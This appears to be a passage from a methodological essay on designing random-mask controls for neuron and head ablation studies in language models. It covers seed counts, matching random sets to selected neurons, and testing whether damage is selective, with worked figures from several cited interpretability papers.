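Here σ(masks) is how much random masks differ from one another, σ(prompts) is how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt, m is the number of random masks and n is the number of prompts. With one mask, adding prompts does not reduce the σ(masks) term. Suppose σ(masks) is 2 points and σ(prompts) is 10. One random mask and 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.2 points, and increasing the prompts to 10,000 reduces it only to 2.0. Using 20 random masks and 100 prompts reduces it to 1.1, and takes 2,100 model runs instead of the 20,000 needed for one mask and 10,000 prompts.

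A paired t-test over prompts does not account for variation between random masks. If two random masks differ at all in their average effect, the difference will become statistically significant with enough prompts.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* identifies feed-forward neurons that respond to particular languages, once using normal sentences and once using sentences with the words shuffled, and zeroes the neurons found both times. It measures the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, using 100 sentences per language. The paper reports one control figure for each comparison and does not state how many random masks that figure is based on.

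The p-values do not track the size of the effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the chosen neurons multiplied perplexity by 1.12 on English text and by 2.79 on Hindi text. Yet the p-value was smaller for English, at about 10⁻⁵⁰ compared with 10⁻¹⁹ for Hindi. This is probably because the English effect was more uniform across sentences, and a paired test gives smaller p-values when the differences are more consistent.

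The controls are better evidence. Across the eight comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B, random masks multiplied perplexity by between 0.95 and 1.06. The Hindi result of 2.79 is far outside that range, and the English result is just outside it. In Gemma-2-2B, random masks multiplied perplexity by between 0.15 and 3.15. Both extremes came from the same 100 Chinese sentences, where one random mask cut perplexity by 85% and another more than tripled it. The two masks may have had different sizes, which could explain part of the difference.

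The smallest p-value in the Gemma results, about 10⁻¹³⁰, comes from an English comparison in which the mask of chosen neurons lowered perplexity by 20% and the random mask lowered it by 69%. Those two masks almost certainly have different effects on English text, but it is unknown whether another random mask would also have lowered perplexity by 69%. The Chinese controls suggest that it might well have raised it.

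The remedy is to average over the prompts first, so that each random mask contributes one number, and then compare the selected mask with those numbers.

### Signs that change with model size

Using few seeds also causes trouble when a study looks for a trend across several models. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models from scratch, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. They identified feed-forward neurons that seemed to respond to a sentence's agent, the person or thing doing the action, and removed them. They then trained the models further to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" and scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones.

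Removing the agent neurons changed the score on agent questions by −2.9 points in the smallest model, then by −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 points in successively larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi concluded that small models need these neurons and that the neurons reduce performance in larger models.

Each figure comes from one training run after the ablation. The seed here controls that extra training, not which neurons a random mask contains, but a single run is just as weak a basis for a trend. The test was also small. The scores are consistent with a set of about 104 agent questions, which would make each question worth about one point. If so, the first three changes are a loss of three questions, a loss of two and a gain of two. The third model got about 13 of the 104 right before the ablation, so the standard error of its score was about 3 points, more than the change itself. Only the last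 result, a gain of about 15 questions, is large enough to need an explanation.

The pair then repeated the experiment on existing models with five seeds each and added random-neuron controls, whose effects stayed near zero. In GPT-2, the effect was −9.4 points at 124 million parameters and −0.8 at 355 million. In Pythia, it was −8.3, −1.5 and +0.5 as the models grew from 70 to 410 million parameters. The last figure has a standard deviation of 1.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.4. These results support the claim that the effect shrinks as models grow, but not that it reverses. They also don't rule out a reversal in the models trained from scratch, because in the replications the pair tested the damaged models without retraining them.

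### When three masks are enough

Some gaps are too wide for any plausible choice of seed to close. Eswar and colleagues, who study weight rows, used three random masks and found an average perplexity near 548,000, with a spread of about 30%. The mask from their attribution method gave 288, which is the better result because the method is meant to find parts the model can do without. Guessing evenly among 128,000 possible tokens would give a perplexity of 128,000, so the random masks made the model worse than uniform guessing.

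If the 30% is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the random average runs from about 140,000 to 960,000. Even the bottom of that range is almost 500 times the attribution method's figure. The comparison is clearer still on a logarithmic scale, which suits perplexity because it grows exponentially with the loss. On that scale, the gap is about 7.5 nats and the spread about 0.3, so the gap is about 25 times the spread, well above the five times required with three masks.

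The main risk with three random masks is missing a rare, catastrophic one. Here the random masks already did more damage than the selected one, so a catastrophic mask would only have widened the gap. The risk matters more when a study claims that ablating its selected neurons does more damage than chance, because a single catastrophic random mask would count against that claim.

Three masks still cannot give an empirical p-value below 0.25, so a study that reports only three should rely on the size of the gap. The same reasoning applies to neurons, because it depends only on the gap and the spread. However, few neuron studies find gaps this large. They more often find differences of a few points or a few tenths of a nat, where the number of masks matters a lot.

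### Adding seeds until the summary settles

No fixed number of seeds suits every experiment, but an experimenter can draw random masks in batches and track the statistic the study will report. For example, they can start with 20 masks and keep doubling the number, up to a limit chosen in advance. They stop early if two doublings in a row each change the random masks' average result by less than a tenth of the gap between that average and the selected set's result.

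A useful second check is to recompute the average with each mask left out in turn. Xu's control on Pythia 1B fails it badly. Ablating the chosen heads gave 0% accuracy and the nine random masks averaged 11.1%, but dropping one mask lowers that average to 8.0%, which shrinks the gap by more than a quarter. The number of masks needed also depends on the size of the effect. At Wilam's first training checkpoint, going from 20 to 200 random sets changed the median by about a quarter, so 20 sets were too few. At the two later checkpoints, where the effect was larger, the median changed by less than a tenth.

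Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, used many more seeds than most ablation studies. They added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures, instead of zeroing neurons, and compared its errors with those of 278 stroke patients. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and proportion of units, with 50 seeds for each, and left out each seed in turn to measure how much the results depended on any one. They also used 20 of the 50 seeds to test adding noise only to units involved in naming. The share of patients whose errors the model could reproduce fell by 1.08 percentage points, well within the variation between seeds.

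Their main result also shows that some summaries keep changing as seeds are added. With a single seed, the model closely reproduced the error patterns of 90.9% of patients on average. Taking the best match for each patient across all 50 seeds raised the figure to 97.8%. A maximum can rise but never fall as seeds are added, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many were used. The same is true of the most damaging random mask in a neuron study. "More damage than any random set" is a much stronger claim with 320 sets than with five, so a study that uses the phrase should report the number of sets.

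An experimenter who adds masks in batches should not stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, because checking it after every batch gives a useless selector several chances to pass. A stable average can also mislead when catastrophic masks are rare. In the invented model with ten indispensable neurons, the first 20 masks contain no catastrophic case 37% of the time, and their average then looks settled at 1 point. Ruling out damage that occurs in one mask out of 20 takes about 60 masks, however steady the first 20 look.

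Wilam's median effect at the end of training was 0.40 nats, and its 95% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.70 even with 200 random sets for each construct. That interval reflects how much the 16 constructs differ from one another, so narrowing it much would require testing more constructs rather than adding random masks.

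## Matching random sets to the selected neurons

Drawing more random masks makes the comparison distribution more precise, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. In the invented example, the selected set and the random masks each contain 500 neurons, so size cannot explain why the selected set does more damage, though other differences could. Suppose the model has 20 layers of 5,000 neurons, and 200 of the selected neurons are in layer 12. A random mask would have about 25 there. If the model depends heavily on layer 12, the selected set could do more damage than almost any random mask, even if its neurons were no more important than others in the same layers.

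A matched random mask removes an explanation of this kind by copying the property behind it.

| Matched property | How to draw the mask | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Draw as many neurons as the selector picked | Losing this many neurons always does this much damage |
| Layer | Count the selected neurons in each layer and draw the same number there | The damage comes from the layers, not the neurons |
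| Module | Count them in each weight matrix or part of the layer and draw the same number there | Some kinds of component are more fragile than others |
| Weight norm (the overall size of a neuron's weights) | Sort neurons into bins by norm and draw the same number from each bin | Losing any neurons with large weights does damage |
| Activation level | Do the same with bins for how often and how strongly neurons fire | The selected neurons are simply more active |
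| Size of the shift | Move each random neuron as far from its usual value as ablation moves a selected one | Ablation pushes the selected neurons further |

An experimenter can match several properties at once by using bins within each layer, but the bins soon get small. In the invented model, ten bins for norm leave 500 neurons per bin in each layer. Crossing these with ten bins for activation level leaves 50 on average, and the most extreme bins may be empty.

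Even the size of the random set needs checking. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablates two groups of attention heads in each of three models, one with three or four heads and the other with eight or nine. In all three models, the accuracy under the random control is identical for both groups, so Xu apparently reused the smaller group's control for the larger group. A fair control for the larger group would have at least twice as many heads.

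### Layer matching and refusal

Eswar and colleagues used layer matching to test whether they had found the weight rows that keep Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from refusing harmful requests. They used 64 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. For each prompt, they measured how much the model favoured words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from an output and divides the credit for it among the model's components. They scored each row by how much more strongly it pushed towards compliance on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text prediction, and set the highest-scoring rows to zero.

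The rows come from both attention and feed-forward matrices, but 77.6% of the top 1% are in the two matrices that compute a feed-forward neuron's activation. Zeroing one of those rows silences the neuron, so the lesson largely applies to neurons too.

For each of five kinds of harmful request, the team built three random masks with the same number of rows in each layer as the chosen mask. They ran the masked models on 500 harmful prompts and counted refusals with a classifier.

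| Kind of request | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate with chosen rows zeroed | Average of three random masks | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

With only three random masks, the p-value for any one kind of request cannot be below 0.25. But the chosen rows exceeded the best random mask by at least 0.42 in every case, while no random mask exceeded its group's average by more than about 0.11. The choice of layers therefore does not explain the refusals.

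The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the random masks also changed the refusal rate. The undamaged model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, and the random masks lowered that to 27.4%. Zeroing the chosen rows therefore raised refusals by about 33 points over the undamaged model, compared with 54 points over the random masks. Papers should report the undamaged model's score beside the random average, because random masks can move the score in the opposite direction from the selected one.

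The medical and legal controls have a different problem. Ji and colleagues removed about 10% of the neurons in the same model at random, and its accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks. The random masks that zeroed 10% of rows therefore probably left a model that could not write a coherent refusal. Zeroing the same share of chosen rows also cut accuracy on grade-school maths to zero, but the model could still refuse. Part of the difference may come from the penalty, which protected rows needed for text prediction in the chosen mask but not in the random ones.

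Eswar and colleagues ran another control, which replaces the refusal score with random noise and appears to keep the penalty. Refusal rates under this control ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 on the same model, so protecting the model's language ability is not enough to produce the refusals.

Layer matching can also overturn a result. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the team zeroed the 30% of rows that each selector ranked as least important for ordinary text, so a good selector should leave perplexity low. Perplexity was 830 with LRP and 98 with integrated gradients, another attribution method. With two simpler selectors, it was about 140,000 for the one based on activation and about 360,000 for the one based on weights and activation together.

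The team then kept each attribution method's number of rows per layer but drew the rows at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, 13 times the perplexity with the rows that method picked. With LRP's layer counts it was 459, lower than LRP's own 830. At this mask size and on this model, LRP's advantage over the simpler selectors seems to come from the layers it favours, and its choice of rows within them was worse than a random draw. Unmatched random masks could not have shown this.

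### Module, weight norm and the number of random neurons

Ji and colleagues call the 90 weight rows and columns whose removal broke Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "keystone neurons". They found 1,077 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same method. They added several controls to test simpler explanations for the collapse. The table gives percent accuracy on general knowledge and maths.

| Intervention | Llama, knowledge | Llama, maths | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, maths |
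|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Keystone neurons zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random neurons zeroed in one kind of matrix (range over six kinds) | 70.2 to 71.8 | 45.0 to 49.8 | 74.0 to 79.5 | 62.8 to 76.4 |
| High-norm neurons zeroed | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone neurons replaced by random neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The module control tests whether one kind of matrix is especially fragile. The largest drop was 12 points, on maths, from zeroing random units in Qwen's attention key matrices. But each mask zeroes units in only one kind of matrix, while the keystone neurons are spread over all six kinds. A closer match would zero as many random units in each matrix of each layer as there are keystone neurons in that matrix.

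Weight norm matters much more. Zeroing high-norm neurons, which made up less than 0.1% of the total, lowered Qwen's maths score of 75 by 64 points. Random masks that ignore norm can therefore badly underestimate the damage from a selector that favours large weights. The high-norm control is a competing selector, not a matched random mask, because it picks neurons with large norms instead of copying the norms of the keystone set. If damage rises with norm, this control is at least as hard to beat as a matched mask.

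The team also measured how many random neurons must be removed before Llama collapses in the same way. Removing 1,408 had little effect. Removing 14,272, about 1%, lowered general knowledge to 49.7% and maths to 13.0%. Maths reached zero at 43,136, and all four benchmarks reached zero only at 144,064, or 1,600 times the number of keystone neurons. A sweep like this is useful when removing the selected set already drives accuracy to zero, because accuracy can't measure any further damage. It also gives a rough idea of the mask size at which random removal is no longer a mild baseline.

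For the last control in the table, Ji and colleagues substituted a random neuron from the same layer and matrix for each keystone neuron, so that later layers received a non-zero signal. The model still collapsed, as it did when they used the keystone neurons' average activations instead. These interventions rule out the value zero as the cause, but both disturb the same 90 positions, so they do not compare the keystone neurons with any others.

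None of these controls matches activation level, although Ji and colleagues chose the keystone neurons for being highly active on every prompt. A useful control would be to zero neurons that are equally active on some prompts but not on all of them.

### Activation level

A selector based on activation picks neurons that are more active than randomly drawn ones, so ablating them removes more signal. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which studied learned features instead of neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal signals as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

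In one experiment, researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated feature to its activations while it wrote. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. The researchers found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic text, and zeroing them lowered the rate to 2.8%.

For the control, they measured how often each feature fired and how strongly it fired when active. They then drew three random sets of 26 features that matched the chosen ones on both measures. Zeroing these sets gave a rate of 4.2%, slightly higher than with no ablation. Matching is essential because most features are inactive most of the time, so an unmatched set would consist mainly of inactive features, and zeroing those changes nothing.

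The evidence is weaker than in the refusal experiment because the chosen features lowered the rate by only one point, and three random sets are too few to estimate well how much such sets vary. McKenzie and colleagues also measured activity in ordinary responses but ran the ablation on responses that they had pushed off topic. The chosen features fire much more strongly in off-topic passages, so they may have been more active during the test than the features matched to them. It is safer to measure activation on the kind of text used in the ablation test.

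The same procedure works for neurons, unless the selector ranks them by activation. If it selects the 500 most active neurons in a model, no equally active neurons remain to draw as controls, so the closest control set is the next 500, which are all somewhat less active.

### Size of the shift

An experimenter can avoid that problem by matching how much ablation changes each neuron's activation, because any neuron's activation can be changed by any amount. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does this for feed-forward neurons. The method selects neurons whose activations in one language differ clearly from those in the others, then ablates each neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages.

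By design, this moves the selected neurons by about 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. A neuron that behaves similarly in every language would barely move. Applying the same ablation to random neurons would therefore do little harm even if the selected neurons had no special role.

For a fairer control, the researchers drew the same number of random neurons from each layer as in the selected set. They shifted each one from its own average in the target language by the same number of standard deviations, and in the same direction, as its selected counterpart. They averaged the results over three seeds.

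| Seven languages, Llama-3.1-8B | Rise in loss on the target language | Rise in loss on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 1.198 nats | 0.006 nats |
| Random neurons, same shift | 0.013 nats | 0.013 nats |

The random neurons produced about 1% of the effect, and they hurt the target language no more than other languages. Halving their shift lowered the damage to 0.006 nats. Results were similar on a second model, SmolLM3-3B, where the selected neurons raised the loss by 1.395 nats and the random ones by 0.010. Three seeds are few, but on Llama a random set would have to do about 90 times the average random set's damage to match the selected neurons. The effect was weakest for Chinese, where the selector found only 27 neurons and ablating them raised the loss by just 0.009 nats.

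Shifting every neuron by the same number of standard deviations can still change the layer's output by different amounts. A two-deviation shift changes a neuron's activation by 2 if its standard deviation is 1, but by only 0.2 if its standard deviation is 0.1. Output weights also determine how strongly the change affects later layers. If the selected neurons vary more or have larger output weights than the random ones, ablating them still changes the layer's output more. A stricter control would match the change in the layer's output.

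### Which neurons belong in the pool

Matching limits the pool of neurons for the random masks, and the experimenter must also decide whether that pool includes the selected neurons. Shi and colleagues, who study circuits of connections rather than neurons, point out that the choice of random sets determines how hard the test is to pass. Including the selected neurons makes it harder, because random masks can then contain some of them and do some of the same damage.

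The overlap between random masks and the selected neurons is negligible in a pool of 100,000 neurons, but layer matching can make it substantial. If all 500 selected neurons are in one layer of 5,000, a layer-matched random mask of the same size contains 50 of them on average. The average effect of the random masks then includes part of the selected set's effect, which makes the gap between the two too small.

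Excluding the selected neurons from the pool solves this but can make the p-value too small. Suppose the whole model depends on one neuron in a layer of 5,000, and a useless selector picks 500 neurons at random. The selected set will include the critical neuron 10% of the time. In those cases, it beats every random mask, however many the experimenter draws, because no mask drawn from the other 4,500 neurons can contain that neuron. The test therefore gives 10% false positives instead of the intended 5%. If the pool includes all 5,000 neurons, about one random mask in ten also contains the critical neuron, so the p-value in those cases is correctly near 0.1.

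The formula for the empirical p-value assumes that the selected set could itself be drawn from the pool, so the random sets used for the p-value should come from the full pool. Drawing only from the unselected neurons gives a cleaner estimate of the effect size. A paper should report both results when they lead to different conclusions. The choice hardly matters in the language-neuron study, because the researchers excluded only the neurons picked by their own selector and an older one, which together make up less than 2% of the model's neurons.

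Random sets drawn from a narrow pool also give no information about neurons outside it. Xu trained a small model from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one of the resulting models, ablating four chosen heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 51.8%. This layer-matched control showed that the chosen heads stood out among their neighbours, but it could not show that the model relied just as heavily on heads elsewhere. Ablating four heads in the first layer, which Xu had identified in a model from another seed, cut accuracy to 25.1%.

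### When the match is too close

Each added matching criterion makes the random neurons more like the selected ones. Over-matching happens when the match is so close that the random masks start to include neurons that do the same job. The gap between the selected and random ablations then shrinks even though the effect is real.

In Xu's work on attention heads, ablating six chosen heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters lowered accuracy at continuing a repeated pattern from 16.1% to 0.85%. Ablating six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the chosen heads were in one layer, and a later screen of the whole model found a fourth head there that also follows the pattern. Three heads drawn at random from that layer's other nine would include the fourth a third of the time. If the random set did include it, part of the drop to 10.6% came from ablating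 a head that follows the pattern.

OLMoE is the more extreme case. Ablating its four matched heads lowers accuracy by 3.50 points, compared with 4.80 for the chosen heads. Xu attributes the gap of only 1.30 points to neighbouring heads doing related work.

The evidence for over-matching is mixed. In OLMoE, 27.3% of heads follow the pattern more than chance would predict, against 4.7% in OLMo 1B, where the matched control did not lower accuracy. But the figure for Pythia 1B is 25.8%, and the matched control did not lower accuracy there either. Given Xu's seed check on OLMoE, an unlucky draw is also at least as likely an explanation as over-matching.

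The 1.30-point gap understates the role of the chosen heads, because accuracy could fall by at most 4.80 points before reaching zero. Xu also tested OLMoE on web text, at places where the next token had already appeared. Ablating the chosen heads there lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating matched heads, and lowered the model's score for the right token 13.5 times as much. The score is the better measure because it can keep falling after accuracy reaches zero.

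An experimenter who suspects over-matching can draw control masks from the whole model, from the same layers, and from the same layers excluding all neurons with high selector scores. If only the masks that may contain high scorers do much damage, the unselected high scorers probably contribute to the same behaviour as the selected neurons. If masks without high scorers do just as much damage, the layers are fragile and the selector has added little.

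Layer matching is less likely to cause this problem for neurons than for heads. A layer may have only 12 or 16 heads, so the control will often include one similar to those selected. In the invented model, suppose the 200 neurons ranked just below the selected ones in layer 12 have a similar function. A layer-matched mask would include only about eight of them. Matching within narrow bins of activation or weight norm raises the risk, because the neurons most similar to the selected ones are also the most likely to share their function.

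### Ablating the whole layer

Random masks show how much damage to expect from an arbitrary choice. Xu also measures the most damage that any choice within the same layers could be expected to do, by ablating every head in them. Xu calls this the upper bound. Dividing the selected set's effect by it gives the share of the layers' contribution that the selected set accounts for:

share = Δ(selected set) / Δ(everything in the same layers)

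Another of Xu's six small models recalled the code word 84.3% of the time. Ablating four chosen heads in the first layer lowered recall to 15.1%, while recall was 84.7% after ablating four others. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer lowered recall to 12.9%. The four chosen heads therefore account for 69.2 of the 71.4 points lost when the whole layer was ablated, or 97%. If their share had been 30%, most of the layer's contribution would have come from heads that the selector did not choose.

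The upper bound can overstate what a layer contributes to one task, because removing a whole layer damages the model's performance in general. In the same model, the loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82 without the four heads and to 3.96 without all 16. A model that predicts text this badly may fail to recall the code word for reasons unrelated to how it normally recalls it.

This matters more for feed-forward neurons, since ablating all of them in a layer removes the layer's MLP. If the 500 selected neurons include some from each of the 20 layers, the upper-bound control ablates every feed-forward neuron in the model, and the result is useless. The control is informative only when the selected neurons cluster in a few layers. In the invented model, the experimenter could apply it to layer 12 alone, comparing the damage from ablating the 200 selected neurons there with the damage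 from ablating all 5,000.

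## Testing whether the damage is selective

A matched random mask shows whether the selected neurons matter more to the target task than similar neurons do, but they could matter just as much to everything else the model does. To claim that 500 neurons support arithmetic in particular, an experimenter also has to show that the model keeps its other abilities without them.

### A difference of differences

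The selectivity of a mask M is the drop it causes on the target task minus the drop it causes on an off-target task:

S(M) = Δ(M, target) − Δ(M, off-target)

In the invented example, ablating 500 neurons lowered accuracy by 30 points on arithmetic and 4 on grammar, so S is 26 points. Arithmetic may be easier to damage than grammar, so the experimenter also computes S for every random mask on the same two question sets and compares the 26 points with those values.

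Measuring selectivity, the drop in arithmetic minus the drop in grammar, can change the result of the random-mask test. Three of the 200 random masks did at least as much damage to arithmetic as the selected set, which gave a p-value of 0.02. Those three masks contained critical neurons, whose loss should hurt grammar too. Suppose the five masks with critical neurons lowered arithmetic by 12, 20, 31, 45 and 60 points and grammar by 10, 23, 29, 44 and 61. Their selectivity then ranges from −3 to 2 points. No random mask comes near the selected set's 26, and the p-value falls to 1/201, or 0.005. If the selected set had lowered arithmetic by 30 points only because it contained a critical neuron, its selectivity would also have been near zero.

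Selectivity (S) has a larger standard error than either drop. The standard error of the grammar drop is about 2.8 points. If 68 arithmetic questions went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the standard error is 3.8 points for the arithmetic drop and 4.7 for S. The 95% interval for S then runs from about 17 to 35 points.

With several off-target tasks, the experimenter can subtract either the average drop or the largest one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed attention heads in three models, measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, and subtracted the largest off-target drop. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the five heads chosen for clock-time arithmetic lowered the log-probability by 1.875 nats on those prompts and by at most 0.486 on any other type, a selectivity of 1.39. Ablation was cleanly selective in 13 of 18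 combinations of model and prompt type. Subtracting the largest drop is stricter, because an average can hide severe damage to one task. But the largest drop also grows by chance as the number of off-target tasks rises, so random masks need to be scored the same way.

Off-target tasks are most informative when they closely resemble the target. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to choose the next step of a formal proof, where some proofs needed one rule and others combined several. In one sparsely connected model, they ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for single-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on combined proofs and largely held on single-rule ones. Because the two kinds of proof share a format and vocabulary, general damage would probably have lowered accuracy on both.

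### What distorts the comparison

Comparing drops in accuracy can mislead when tasks start at different accuracies. When Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general knowledge fell from 71.3% to zero and maths from 49.6% to zero. Subtracting the drops gives these neurons a selectivity of 21.7 points for general knowledge, although removing them destroyed both abilities. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rarely falls far below chance. In Li and Subramani's work, Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on a true-or-false logic task before ablation, so it had almost no above-chance accuracy to lose.

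Scores near the top of the scale cause a similar problem. People often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession, and psychologists have disagreed about whether a harder first target makes this worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* compares the conflicting experiments. Scores converged near 100% in every experiment that found an effect and in none of the others. In an ablation study, if the off-target task is very easy for the model, ablation can greatly weaken the model's ability to do it before causing any extra mistakes, so the damage looks more selective than it is.

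Ratios are unstable when the off-target drop is small. Han and colleagues ablated language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, which lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 on others, a ratio of 49. If the second drop had been 0.8 points, the ratio would have been about 25, while the difference would have moved only from 19.2 to 18.8. Ratios to the starting loss are also unstable when that loss is small. In Wilam's study, ablating the neurons for Python's "try" statement raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than ablating a random set did, which is 68 times the undamaged model's loss of 0.088 nats. The same increase on a construct with a starting loss of 0.88 nats would give a ratio of 6.8.

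The choice between accuracy and loss can also make damage look selective. Suppose a model gets 95% on one task and 70% on another, and an ablation lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1 on both. Accuracy falls to 87.5% on the first task and 46.2% on the second, so the second task loses 16 points more even though the damage is equal in log-odds. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem in psychology, where two factors can be independent on one scale and interact on another. One remedy is to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales, as *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* does for response times.

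The invented example mostly avoids this objection because both tasks start at 80%. Under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores and treats both tasks alike, a fall to 50% remains larger than a fall to 76%. Choosing off-target tasks with the same starting accuracy and chance level as the target task therefore solves several problems.

### Damage in both directions

A one-way result could arise because arithmetic is the more fragile task, so that any serious damage hurts it more than grammar. To test this, the experimenter also selects 500 neurons for grammar and ablates them.

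| Neurons ablated | Drop on arithmetic | Drop on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 500 selected for arithmetic | 30 points | 4 points |
| 500 selected for grammar | 3 points | 25 points |

The first mask hurt arithmetic more than grammar and the second did the opposite, so arithmetic isn't simply more fragile. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

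*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that no single process can explain why arithmetic is worse under one mask and grammar is worse under another. Suppose both scores depend only on one quantity p, such as the model's general health, and neither score rises when p falls. Arithmetic is worse under the first mask, so p must be lower under the first mask than under the second. But grammar is worse under the second mask, so p must also be lower under the second than under the first, which is a contradiction.

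The proof that damage is selective compares the two masks on the same task, down the columns of the table. Comparing along the rows, to check that each mask hurts its own task more than the other task, is a weaker test. Suppose task A starts at 20% and drops to zero under light damage, while task B starts at 80% and declines slowly. A light mask might lower A by 20 points and B by 5, and a heavy mask might lower A by 20 and B by 60. Each mask then hurts a different task more, even though the same general damage, at two levels of severity, explains both results. Comparing down the columns reveals this, because A loses 20 points under both masks.

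A double dissociation rules out a single shared cause, but it doesn't prove that each ability has its own module. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes a long dispute over whether the inference has to assume modules from the start. The test also can't be used when one task contains the other. In Sheng and Fu's proofs, a model that could no longer apply a single rule should fail the combined proofs too, so damage could not easily impair the single rules and spare the combined proofs.

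Selective damage also doesn't show what the component does. Quirke copied the output of the leading time-arithmetic head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have shifted the answer towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction prompt, so the head seems to carry general context that time problems need. The same test would work on a set of neurons.

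### Four abilities in six models

Han and colleagues tested selectivity in both directions. They used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning, and nine each on physical and social reasoning. They kept only problems that the model solved in both the original and altered versions, and dropped tasks on which it did so less than 60% of the time (chance is 25%). Average accuracy in the four domains was between 81% and 85%, so differences in starting accuracy are unlikely to explain the results.

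For each task, they ablated that task's top 0.1% of neurons and tested each model on the other 45 tasks. The table gives the drops in accuracy, averaged over the six models.

| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
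| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

In every domain, ablating the domain's own neurons did the most damage to its tasks. Han and colleagues call the language neurons the most selective because their ratio of the first column to the second is 44, against 11 for formal reasoning. Formal reasoning ranks first if selectivity is measured by the difference between the columns, which is 29.0, against 19.9 for language.

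To get p-values, the team shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and recomputed the gap each time. The gap was significant in both directions for three domains. For social reasoning the p-values were 0.074 and 0.146, so the case for separate social neurons is weaker.

The ablation experiment used other tasks' neurons as comparison masks, which match the selected ones in size, selector and, roughly, depth in the network. They are a harder control than random neurons because they include whatever the selector tends to favour on any task. But the experiment included no random masks, so it cannot show whether the small cross-domain drops exceed the damage that random masks would cause.

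The team repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with three replacement values. These are the differences between the drop in a domain's own tasks and the drop in other domains' tasks, in points:

| Domain | Value from the altered prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Formal reasoning | 30.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 11.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Social reasoning | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

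Counting both directions, 23 of the 24 comparisons were significant, though some of the significant differences are only about a point.

### Circuits that harm every task

Li and Subramani found components that pass the random-mask test but are not selective. They used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, picking the right name, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and separately from single feed-forward neurons.

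The consistency measure is the share of a single prompt's top 10% of units that the task's circuit covers. Neurons scored far lower than heads and blocks, and their share was practically zero when a unit had to rank in the top 10% for 85% of the prompts to be included in the circuit.

Their measure of specificity keeps the task fixed and changes the mask:

gap(A) = drop on A from A's circuit − average drop on A from the other tasks' circuits

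Both terms come from the same task, so differences in starting level between tasks cannot create a gap. For heads and blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points under one attribution method and 5.4 under the other. For neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

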